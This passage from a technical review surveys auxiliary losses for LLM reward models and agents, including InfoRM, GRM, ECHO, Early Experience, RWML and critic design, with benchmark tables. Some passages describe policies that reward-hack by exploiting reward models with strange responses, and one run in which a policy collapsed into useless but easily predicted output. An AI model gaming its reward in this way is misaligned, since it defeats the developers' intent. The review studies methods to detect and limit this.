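On helpfulness prompts with a 7-billion-parameter chat model, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM-trained policy in 54.5% of comparisons and the policy trained with an ordinary reward model in 12.0%, with ties in the rest. Adding the best KL penalty the researchers could find to the ordinary policy's training changed these figures to 49.0% and 19.5%, which narrowed the gap from 42.5 to 29.5 percentage points.

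*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on four base models and newer benchmarks. One of these, RM-Bench, tests sensitivity to small differences in meaning and resistance to style bias, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). The last two columns compare a policy trained with InfoRM and no KL penalty to one trained with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

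| Base model | RewardBench, ordinary → InfoRM | RM-Bench, ordinary → InfoRM | Helpfulness prompts, wins / losses | Harmlessness prompts, wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.9 → 68.7 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 → 71.2 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 63.1% / 12.1% | 25.1% / 27.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0 → 72.1 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 70.5% / 9.1% | 37.6% / 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% |

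InfoRM's gain in accuracy is small on RM-Bench, and on RewardBench it shrinks steadily as the ordinary reward model gets better. Policies trained with InfoRM won easily on helpfulness prompts. On harmlessness prompts, they lost to policies trained with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty for two of the four base models, despite the paper's statement that InfoRM consistently outperforms existing approaches. The contrastive reward model had improved ranking much more than it improved the policy, but InfoRM did the reverse, presumably because the benchmarks contain few of the strange responses that a policy finds when it exploits a reward model.

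Miao and colleagues found that those strange responses stand out in InfoRM's compressed representation. Responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking lay far from the responses the model gave before RL, which was not reliably true in an ordinary reward model's representation. Their 2025 version therefore subtracts a penalty for distance:

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \eta \sqrt{(s - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - m)}$$

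where $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $s$ over the earlier responses, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With it, InfoRM beat the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty on harmlessness prompts for all four base models. This is one of the few cases in which a reward model's representation, and not just its score, takes part in training the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) goes the other way and feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model. Its theorem says that this tightens an upper bound on the reward model's error, but only on the condition that the combined features are already useful.

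Although GRM preserves information that predicts text and InfoRM discards information that doesn't predict preferences, both improved rankings on unfamiliar data and reduced over-optimisation. Part of the benefit may simply come from preventing a large network from overfitting a limited set of labels. Training reward models on the same preference pairs, using each method alone and both combined, would help settle this.

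### Better data

Neither loss adds information about which responses people prefer. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) criticizes GRM's approach for this. GRM still gets only one preference label for a whole response.

More and better labels appear to help far more than auxiliary losses. On RM-Bench, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists an earlier Skywork reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, at 72.1. Its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2, uses a base model of the same family and size and scores 92.8 in *Skill-RM* (2026). Its developers concentrated on curating a much larger set of preferences. Other training details may have changed too, but the gain of about 20 points is much larger than InfoRM's 0.4 to 1.2.

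The ranking is similar on a harder benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Each of its prompts calls for a particular style, so the best of four sound answers depends on what the user asked for. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward model configurations, including a GRM based on Llama 3.1 8B. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 70.0%. The models had different training data, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of GRM's loss. Training on Skywork's data with and without the text loss would isolate it. Yang and colleagues' results suggest a gain of a point or two at most, since the advantage on RewardBench had already shrunk with 400,000 training pairs.

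### Writing a judgement before scoring

A generative reward model keeps the language model whole and has it produce its verdict as text, often after writing out its reasons. It can check a calculation or compare a response with the instructions point by point, whereas a scalar reward model has to reach its score in a single pass. *Skill-RM*, which gives a general language model a reusable evaluation procedure, compares both kinds:

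| Reward model | Kind | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B | generative | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Skill-RM, 27B | generative | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM, 122B | generative | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

The 27-billion-parameter judge scores 0.6 points higher on average than the best scalar model, but it is more than three times as large and has to generate text for every verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved much more with size. Its conclusion that scalar models scale poorly may partly reflect their training data, since the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beats the 70-billion-parameter one on all three benchmarks.

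Generative judges can also be unstable. In Zhou and Li's tests, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that ranked all four answers at once got 69.8% of pairs right, matching the best scalar model. But when they rephrased the prompt twice without changing its meaning, it gave the same ranking all three times in only 16% of cases, against 58% for the scalar model. The Qwen3 model was prompted to judge without being specially trained for it, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

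The reason for GRM's loss doesn't apply to a generative reward model, because no random head replaces the token-output layer. A judge trained on written judgements also already has a token loss as its main objective. An information bottleneck might still help such a judge ignore length or style, but none of these comparisons adds one, so they provide no evidence that representation losses improve generative reward models.

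Auxiliary losses may still be useful where a scalar score remains part of the system. RL requires scores for many responses, and generating a written judgement for each takes a lot of computation. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines scalar and generative scoring to reduce computation, and *Reason Only When Needed* uses the model's own uncertainty to decide when to write out its reasoning. In a combined system, an error in the quick score does damage mainly when the system also fails to switch to longer reasoning, and an ordinary scalar model is most likely to cause that failure on unfamiliar responses.

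## Predicting what the environment will answer

GRM's token loss trains a reward model on text that people and language models write. An agent that runs commands or opens web pages also reads text from its environment, and training the agent to predict that text could teach it what its actions do.

Control researchers call a model that predicts what follows from an action a world model. DreamerV3, a well-known example, worked on more than 150 tasks with one fixed set of hyperparameters, and according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV3 compresses each observation into a latent state and learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues, given the agent's actions. It also learns to reconstruct the image from the latent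 state. The policy and value function then learn entirely from sequences that the world model generates. Newt instead uses its world model for planning, and MR.Q uses its predictions only as an auxiliary loss.

### Text the agent did not write

An agent with tools has an environment to predict, unlike a model that answers a question in a single response. The agent sends a command or message, and a terminal, a website or a customer responds. Whether a test passes or a page shows an error depends on things the agent doesn't control and often can't see.

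Developers normally leave these replies out of the training loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, treats this as a strict rule for fine-tuning on examples, on the grounds that a model trained to predict tool output will learn to make it up instead of calling the tool.

The auxiliary loss breaks this rule on purpose. For a history $s$, an action $a$ and the observation $o'$ that comes back, it is

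$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{env}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(o' \mid s, a)\big]$$

Predicting the environment's response is ordinary next-token prediction, so it avoids the averaging problem of latent prediction. The same parameters $\theta$ make these predictions and produce the agent's actions. Suppose an agent has deleted a configuration file and now runs a program that needs it. To predict the error message, the agent must record in its hidden states that the file is gone, and the same information could have stopped it from running the program.

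But if the agent improves, the cause may be something other than a better representation. The agent has also read more text from the environment, including the names of objects and the format of valid commands. It may also have learned to write out more reasoning before acting, which would help even if the representation stayed the same. One control is to train on real observations paired with the wrong actions. An agent that gains just as much from these has not benefited from learning what its actions do. Another control is to test the agent without written reasoning.

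### Adding terminal output to the RL loss

The language method that most resembles UNREAL is ECHO, from Microsoft Research. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, train agents to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. Their baseline is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of critic-free training, with a reward of 1 if the task's tests pass and 0 otherwise. Often fewer than 15% of an 8-billion-parameter model's attempts succeeded. If all sampled attempts at a task fail, GRPO learns nothing from them, although they are full of file listings and error messages. ECHO adds the prediction loss on this output:

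$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{env}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

The network already processes the output to choose the next command, so the extra loss needs no further attempts and very little computation.

| Starting model | Training | Held-out tasks of the training kind | OpenThoughts-TBLite | TerminalBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 54.9% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
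| Qwen3-8B | ECHO | 63.7% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on expert demonstrations | GRPO | 63.5% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on expert demonstrations | ECHO | 73.1% | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | GRPO | 60.3% | 9.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | ECHO | 65.0% | 15.1% | 10.8% |

Shrivastava and colleagues emphasise that ECHO about doubled the success rate on TerminalBench-2.0, a hard public benchmark. Over 445 attempts, five at each of 89 tasks, the smaller model went from 12 successes to 23, and the model with expert demonstrations gained one. The improvements of 5 to 10 points on the held-out tasks are better evidence. These improvements also suggest that the warning in *What Broke & Why* did not come true here, because an agent that invented its tool output should have solved fewer tasks.

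ECHO and GRPO used the same tasks and the same number of training steps, so additional interaction doesn't explain the difference. ECHO also made the models better at prediction. On terminal output from a stronger model's attempts at the held-out tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model's loss per token fell from 0.24 to 0.07, while GRPO alone hardly changed it. This doesn't prove that better prediction caused the higher success rate.

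One experiment by Shrivastava and colleagues comes closer to isolating the representation. They took their best 8-billion-parameter model, removed the reward and trained it for another 100 steps on terminal output alone. The loss excluded every token the model wrote, so its behaviour could change only through parameters shared by prediction and action. Success rose by 10.0 points on a new set of Python tasks, 5.2 on another unfamiliar set and 3.8 on the familiar one, but fell by 3.9 on TBLite. The researchers suspect the results differ because Python's error messages directly indicate the next fix, while the TBLite tasks depend more on files and processes that the output doesn't show. These figures are for the best checkpoint on each set, and for the unfamiliar tasks the researchers first discarded attempts with malformed commands. Repeating the experiment with output shuffled between commands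 would show whether the model needs each command's actual output or just more terminal text.

The loss weight $\lambda$ also matters. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked, but at 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, in some runs the policy collapsed into attempts whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task.

Several other groups published similar methods in 2026. *TAPO* uses the same loss and justifies it as a way to shape the representation that the policy shares. *EnvRL* adds an inverse dynamics loss, which trains the model to predict an action from the states before and after it, and lowers the weight of both auxiliary losses during training. It reports gains across several environments, model sizes and RL algorithms.

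### Trying the actions an expert did not take

Many websites provide no reliable reward, so developers often train web agents by imitation of expert demonstrations instead. The agent then sees only good actions and never learns what happens after a bad one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, fill this gap without a reward. At each state $s_i$ of a demonstration, the model proposes several alternative actions $a_i^j$. The researchers execute each one and record the state $s_i^j$ that results, such as an error message after an invalid date in a flight-booking form. The model first trains on these triples with

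$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta\big(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j\big)$$

and then on the expert's actions. Zhang and colleagues call the first stage implicit world modelling (IWM). In a second method, self-reflection, the model sees the outcomes of the expert action and an alternative, and explains why the expert's choice was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by the expert action.

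They tested both methods in eight environments with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each method had the same number of training steps as plain imitation. The table gives results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. These are success rates, except for SearchQA, which is scored by word overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Imitation | With next-state prediction | With self-reflection |
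|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld, simulated experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner, itineraries | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3, tool calls over several turns | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench, customer service | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA, questions that need a search | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
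| WebArena-Lite, general web tasks | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Next-state prediction beat imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment, by 5.0 points on average. The gain was largest on WebShop, where it reached 18.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. The gain was often larger on unfamiliar tasks, such as new ALFWorld rooms, where it was 14.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model still benefited on WebArena, although the researchers trained only small matrices added to it.

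The advantage also lasted through later RL. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO with identical settings from each starting point on WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA. The models that had learned to predict next states finished higher on all three. Their lead over imitation grew on ALFWorld and shrank on the other two.

Self-reflection produced an average gain of 6.5 points, compared with 5.0 for next-state prediction, from the same kind of interaction. Self-reflection expresses the lesson as written reasoning, so a model can learn from consequences without an objective aimed at its representation. Next-state prediction adds no reasoning to its training examples, so explicit reasoning is a less likely cause of its gain.

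Additional data is harder to rule out, since the recorded triples can outnumber the expert's actions by ten to one. The closest thing to a control uses DPO to make the expert's action more probable than the same alternative actions, without including their outcomes. DPO scored between imitation and next-state prediction on both WebShop (53.1%) and ALFWorld (82.8%), but these were its best results before training collapsed within tens of steps. Training on mismatched next states would have been a cleaner test.

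### Rewarding the right meaning

Word-for-word prediction penalises a model for describing the right outcome in the wrong words. If the environment answers "On the sidetable you see a mug and a tomato", the prediction "There is a tomato next to a mug on the table" is as good for planning, but it would do badly under a token loss. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, which gives credit for such answers. The model receives the history and an action, reasons in writing, and then describes the next state as $\hat{s}'$. An off-the-shelf embedding model $E$ compares the description with the real next state $s'$:

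$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}'), E(s')\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

GRPO trains the model on this reward, using interactions that the model itself collected. Ordinary RL on task success can follow. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for ALFWorld and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for τ² Bench, where the agent solves customers' problems by talking to a simulated customer and calling tools. These are the average success rates:

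| Training | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Word-for-word prediction | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| RL on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Word-for-word prediction, then RL | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then RL | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| Imitation of an expert | 82.5% | 43.7% |
| Early Experience's next-state prediction with imitation | 83.1% | 43.3% |

RWML improved both models without any reward for completing tasks, and it added 6.9 and 5.7 points when RL followed. Word-for-word prediction made both models worse and added little or nothing after RL.

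But that comparison changes three things at once. RWML rewards meaning instead of wording, uses RL instead of fine-tuning, and has the model reason before it predicts. The word-for-word version trains the model to reply with an observation and no reasoning, which may well have made it less likely to reason before acting. A test of whether rewarding meaning matters would keep the reasoning and the RL but reward exact wording.

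The last two rows show a different group's test of Early Experience, which found smaller gains than the original. On familiar ALFWorld tasks with the same base model, Zhang and colleagues had reported an improvement from 78.1% to 82.8%. In the RWML experiments, imitation alone reached 84.9% and next-state prediction reached 85.6%. On unfamiliar tasks, the improvement was 0.5 points, compared with 6.2 in the original. The stronger baseline removed most of the benefit, much as image cropping had removed most of the gain from CURL.

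In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) train a model to design molecules and, as part of the same action, write down the properties it expects before an evaluator measures them. The reward combines the quality of the molecule with the accuracy of the prediction. The researchers argue that this improves the internal state from which the model generates both the molecule and the prediction. But the model can also read its prediction before it continues, so better explicit reasoning would produce the same result.

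### Wrong observations and coin flips

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, ran the control that the earlier studies lacked. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld with an RWML-style reward. For the first version, the reward was based on comparing the model's prediction with the true next observation. For the second, the comparison was with a real observation from a different point in the data. For the third, a coin flip decided the reward, regardless of what the model wrote. A separate language model judged how often each version predicted the true outcome.

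| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Success in one attempt, no list of valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% |

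When the prompt included the usual list of valid actions, training on wrong observations kept 89% of the gain in single-attempt success, and training with the coin flip kept 73%. Without the list, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three. All success rates on ScienceWorld were below 2%, so the differences are weak evidence.

The untrained model's failures explain a good part of this. It failed to produce an executable action in 63% of its steps and repeated itself in a quarter of them. All three kinds of training reduced failed steps to between 14% and 20% and repetition to about 3% or less. The trained models also compared more possible actions in their written reasoning. It is not obvious why a random reward should have these effects, but Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which uninformative rewards improved mathematical reasoning too. Random rewards also helped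 a model that reads screenshots. It solved 80 of 201 web tasks at least once in 64 attempts, up from 70.

This greatly weakens RWML's result without task rewards, because most of the jump from 13.0% to 32.6% could have come from training on almost anything. Correct observations still gave the best single-attempt success when the model had a list of actions, so their content may contribute a few points. The audit is weaker evidence about RWML's lead after RL, since its main comparisons stop before any training on task success. ECHO and Early Experience also had stronger baselines. GRPO or imitation had already taught those baseline models to produce valid actions, so the gains over them can't come simply from learning to do that. Each method still needs its own mismatched control.

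Some evidence does support the link that the other studies assume between prediction, representation and reward. Che and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues (2025) in which a model was trained to predict the states of a Rubik's cube. A simple classifier could then read the state from its activations more accurately, and the models whose activations represented the state most clearly gained the most from later RL. However, unlike a website, a Rubik's cube has a small, exact state. What a model learns about its environment can also survive RL. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that RL on the task alone made a model worse at predicting next states, but that a model first trained to predict them kept most of its improvement.

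### What the next observation leaves out

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, object to using the next observation as the training target. A world-modelling loss trains an agent to predict whatever the environment shows after an action, which may not be what the agent needs to know. For example, an agent that has to heat an apple opens the microwave and reads that there is an egg inside. Predicting the egg doesn't help with the task. The useful fact, that the agent can heat the apple while still holding it, appears only after a different action.

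In Agent-Authored World Modeling (AAWM), the policy writes three claims about the environment at each state, along with three open questions whose answers could affect its next action. The method searches recorded transitions for evidence on each claim and question. A 30-billion-parameter language model then uses the evidence to write a short text that answers the questions and corrects incorrect claims. The policy first trains to produce this text from the current state, then learns from 32 expert trajectories, and finally trains with GRPO.

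| Model and environment | No world modelling | Next-observation prediction | AAWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ALFWorld | 74.0% | 76.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, WebShop | 59.4% | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ALFWorld | 84.6% | 86.7% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WebShop | 70.6% | 73.2% | 76.6% |

AAWM beat next-observation prediction by about 6 points for the smaller model and a little over 3 for the larger one. Next-observation prediction beat no world modelling in all four comparisons, although several of these gains were no larger than the variation between training runs. Before RL, next-observation prediction could lower the success rate. On ALFWorld, the smaller model succeeded 12.0% of the time after imitation alone, 3.1% with next-observation prediction and 24.7% with AAWM.

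Cai and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for AAWM's lead. It stayed ahead when both methods trained on the same number of target tokens, and when the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote its own targets in place of the larger model. Removing the questions lowered the 24.7% to 18.0%, and removing the retrieved evidence lowered it to 19.3%.

Even so, AAWM's success is poor evidence for better representations. Its targets are plain-language explanations, and on ALFWorld the policies trained on them wrote about 70% more text per response than those trained on next observations. Most of the extra text was reasoning, so the policies may have learned to reason about the right things instead of learning better representations. Testing all the policies without written reasoning would help separate these explanations. A mismatched control would also help, particularly because a panel of language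 models judged only 80% of the sampled targets factually correct.

Other researchers still predict the next observation but change the loss. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) points out that observations contain product names, identifiers and random strings that nobody could predict. If the model gives such a token a probability of $p$, the ordinary loss $-\log p$ pushes up its logit with strength $1-p$, which is close to 1 for a random string. The paper uses $1-p$ as the loss instead, which reduces the push to $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%. It also drops tokens that the model already predicts confidently. *Antares* (2026), which describes models that look for security flaws in code, replaces exact token prediction with an objective on the output's representation. At every model size, this was a better starting point for RL than either ordinary fine-tuning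 or token prediction.

How much of an observation a model can predict depends on the environment. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models predict the next state and reward exactly. Adding three examples to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's prediction accuracy from 56.8% to 73.1% on ScienceWorld (also called SciWorld). On WebShop, its accuracy with three examples was 56.7%, slightly lower than without them. The paper says that few-shot accuracy on WebShop levels off around the mid-50s, but that fits only this model. The other six scored between 62% and 66%.

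After fine-tuning on tens of thousands of recorded trajectories, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model predicted the environment's response with 99.9% accuracy on ALFWorld and 98.6% on SciWorld, but only 79.1% on WebShop. Much of a WebShop page is a list of search results, which can't be predicted from the query without knowing the shop's catalogue. Plans that GPT-4o made in the simulated shop worked only 56% as well in the real shop as plans it made there. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the plans worked almost as well.

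This makes Early Experience's large gains on WebShop look surprising. According to Cai and colleagues, the original method predicted a summary of each WebShop page instead of its full text. This may explain the gains, because a summary can leave out the catalogue and keep what the action changed. In one of their experiments, predicting raw observations lowered success on WebShop from 94.5% to 83.0%, and predicting summaries restored it to 94.5%.

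Li and colleagues also trained agents to predict next states before imitation and RL, and these agents finished with higher success rates on ALFWorld and SciWorld. Another group finding a benefit that lasted through RL is encouraging, but the comparison again did not include agents trained on mismatched states.

### A comparison with equal data

In chess, researchers can generate any amount of extra data and check every answer. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned language models to choose the best move in a position, with a chess engine supplying the correct answers. They trained the models at the same time on other tasks about the board:

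$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{move}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}^{(i)}$$

The most useful auxiliary tasks were predicting the board after a move and naming a legal move. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that read the board as a text diagram, the results were:

| Training examples | Best move found |
|---|---|
| 100,000 best moves | 20.6% |
| 200,000 best moves | 21.4% |
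| 300,000 best moves | 22.2% |
| 100,000 best moves and 200,000 examples of next boards and legal moves | 22.6% |

Learning what moves do therefore helped about as much as 200,000 more examples of the task itself. The difference between the last two rows is too small to be meaningful with 5,000 test positions. But the auxiliary examples take much less computation to produce, because the answers follow from the rules of chess and no engine has to search for the best move.

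Kim and colleagues also tried 200,000 examples of tasks less connected to actions. Some only required copying or reversing a row of the diagram, and others required reporting facts about the position, such as the number of pieces. Both kinds gave smaller and less consistent gains. Extra practice with the board format therefore can't explain the whole gain, so this result is better evidence for the value of learning dynamics than most of the experiments with agents. Predicting boards and finding legal moves each gave a modest improvement, and the two worked best together.

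In the title, "representation" means the way the text describes a board, not the model's activations. Prediction accuracy depends heavily on the notation. Before any training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predicted the next board with 47.4% accuracy from a diagram but 3.9% from FEN, a compact notation that puts the board on one line. After training on diagrams with the auxiliary tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model found the best move in 20.2% of positions written in FEN, about the same as the 19.9% for a model trained directly on moves in FEN. What it learned from diagrams was therefore not tied to that notation.

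Training the skills separately and combining them only at inference did not reproduce the gain. This fits the idea that the auxiliary tasks improve features that the move task also uses. But all the training examples contained written reasoning, so the models may instead have learned to consider legal moves and their results more carefully in writing. Asking for moves without reasoning would distinguish the two explanations. Kim and colleagues used only fine-tuning on examples, so their experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would remain after RL.

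## What text generation is like as an environment

Most of the control losses changed when researchers applied them to language models. SF-GEN's sum over future steps shrank to a single term, and the contrastive reward model seems to have learned more from preference labels than from the order of events. One explanation is that text generation lacks many of the problems that control researchers designed these losses to solve. The effect of every action is certain, the whole state is visible, pretraining has already supplied good features, and a developer can estimate how promising an unfinished text is by having the model finish it several times.

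All four premises are largely true of a model that answers a question on its own, though each leaves a hard part of the problem unsolved. They are much less true of a model that uses tools or talks to people.

### The next state is certain, the outcome is not

A robot's encoder has to support predictions about friction, slipping and collisions. For text, a model of the transitions would have nothing to learn.

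This makes one simple training method safer than it is for robots. Success conditioning collects many attempts, keeps the successful ones and trains the policy to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, writes the resulting policy as

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(a_t = a \mid s_t = s,\, R = 1)$$

where $R = 1$ means that the attempt succeeded. A robot may have succeeded because a ball happened to roll towards it, and copying its movements will not make the ball roll that way again. Text has no such luck. For a given prompt, a policy that imitates the successful responses exactly will pass through the same unfinished texts as they did, equally often. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers is therefore a sound way to improve it, with no value function or world model.

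The improvement may be tiny, though. In one of Russo's examples, a policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating its successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always taking the better action would raise it to 50.5%. Russo proves that the relative gain at a state is at least the variance of the Q-values across the policy's actions, divided by the square of their mean. So the method learns quickly only where the choice of token matters a lot. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that most steps in a model's solutions to competition problems hardly change its chance of success.

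Deterministic transitions don't show which steps in a response affect its outcome. The model still samples the rest of the response at random, so the likely outcome has to be estimated. Go also has fixed rules and a fully visible board, but *Le Critique* (2026) points out that AlphaGo and AlphaZero both relied on a learned value network.

### A visible state can still be hard to judge

CURL's encoder had to recover joint positions from pixels, whereas a language model receives the state directly. Russo notes that transformers make it practical to use the full history as the state. One of the main reasons for using auxiliary losses in control is therefore absent in text generation.

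But a critic, the network that learns a value function, may have all the information it needs and still be unable to compute the value. Similarly, a half-finished Sudoku determines whether the entries so far are correct, but finding out may require solving the puzzle. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses complexity theory to argue that this is a general obstacle for critics. An ordinary language critic reads the unfinished text once and outputs a number. A transformer of fixed depth can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, and computing the value function of some decision processes is believed to take more. This argument concerns the worst case and doesn't show that the values of ordinary mathematical solutions are this hard to compute.

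Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would complete a partial solution correctly. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and repeated runs at the same size gave very different results. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 were more accurate at every size and improved with size. Given eight possible next steps, the reasoning critic picked the best one 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance.

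If the problem is too little computation, an auxiliary loss on the critic's representation won't solve it. But the ordinary critics had lost their token-output layer, while the reasoning critics kept it, so some of the difference may come from the damage to pretrained features that GRM's token loss was meant to prevent. Training an ordinary critic with GRM's loss would help test this.

The reasoning critic also produced a slightly better policy. After RL, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.90%, compared with 50.39% for PPO with an ordinary critic and 50.22% for GRPO. Nearly all of this lead came from two of the six benchmarks, and each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

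Showing a critic something the policy can't see, such as the correct solution, is a way to help it that takes less compute. *Le Critique* proposes such critics, and Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) also use them in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. The extra information does not bias training as long as it is independent of the token being evaluated, given the text so far. The developer discards the critic after training, so the policy never needs the solution. Such critics can be useful, which shows that the visible text is often not enough for a critic in practice.

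### Are the pretrained features good enough?

Unlike UNREAL, a language model starts RL with pretrained features. Exploration is a good test of how useful these features are, because it requires some way to recognise a new kind of response. Control researchers often train extra networks to do this. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model's existing hidden states instead.

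They average the last layer's hidden states over a response to get a vector $h$. If the earlier responses have vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the novelty of a new one is

$$h^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the only earlier response has the vector $(1, 0)$. Another response with the same vector scores 0.5, while one with the vector $(0, 1)$ scores 1.

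Tuyls and colleagues first used this measure to pick varied answers from a large pool. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this improved the number of answers a checker had to test before finding a correct one by over 50% on four sets of mathematics and coding problems. They then added a version of the measure to the reward as an exploration bonus during RL on a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, that model solved as many problems with 80 attempts at each as a model trained with plain GRPO did with 256. With many attempts, plain GRPO made the model worse than it was before RL, and the exploration bonus prevented this. A rival method that gives more reward to unlikely answers did slightly better with up to 64 attempts.

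So the pretrained features can distinguish useful new approaches without an auxiliary loss to shape them, although the weakest models gained nothing from the bonus or got worse. The bonus also failed to help when the pool contained answers sampled at a high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect this is because incoherent answers also look novel. They did not compare the original features with ones improved by an auxiliary loss, so we don't know whether the original features are the best available.

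However, work on language critics provides some evidence that text generation still poses a representation problem. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) argues that these critics may fail partly because their representations don't match the way the policy uses earlier text, and that value learning itself may suit language well. If so, critic-free training avoids the representation problem without solving it.

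### Small changes to the weights

If pretraining has supplied the features, RL should need to change little of the model. Two studies from 2025 seem to support this. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after RL and found that only 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed. Training just those parameters produced nearly the same model. In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to frozen weights. In RL on mathematics problems, the adapters matched full fine-tuning even at the lowest possible rank, 1.

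Both studies measured weights, but representations are activations. A small weight change in an early layer affects every later layer, and rank-1 adapters in each layer can together greatly change what the network computes. Weights can also change without affecting any activation that matters for the task. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the weight changes, although sparse, had nearly full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions. Low-rank adapters can evidently reach the same reward through different weight changes.

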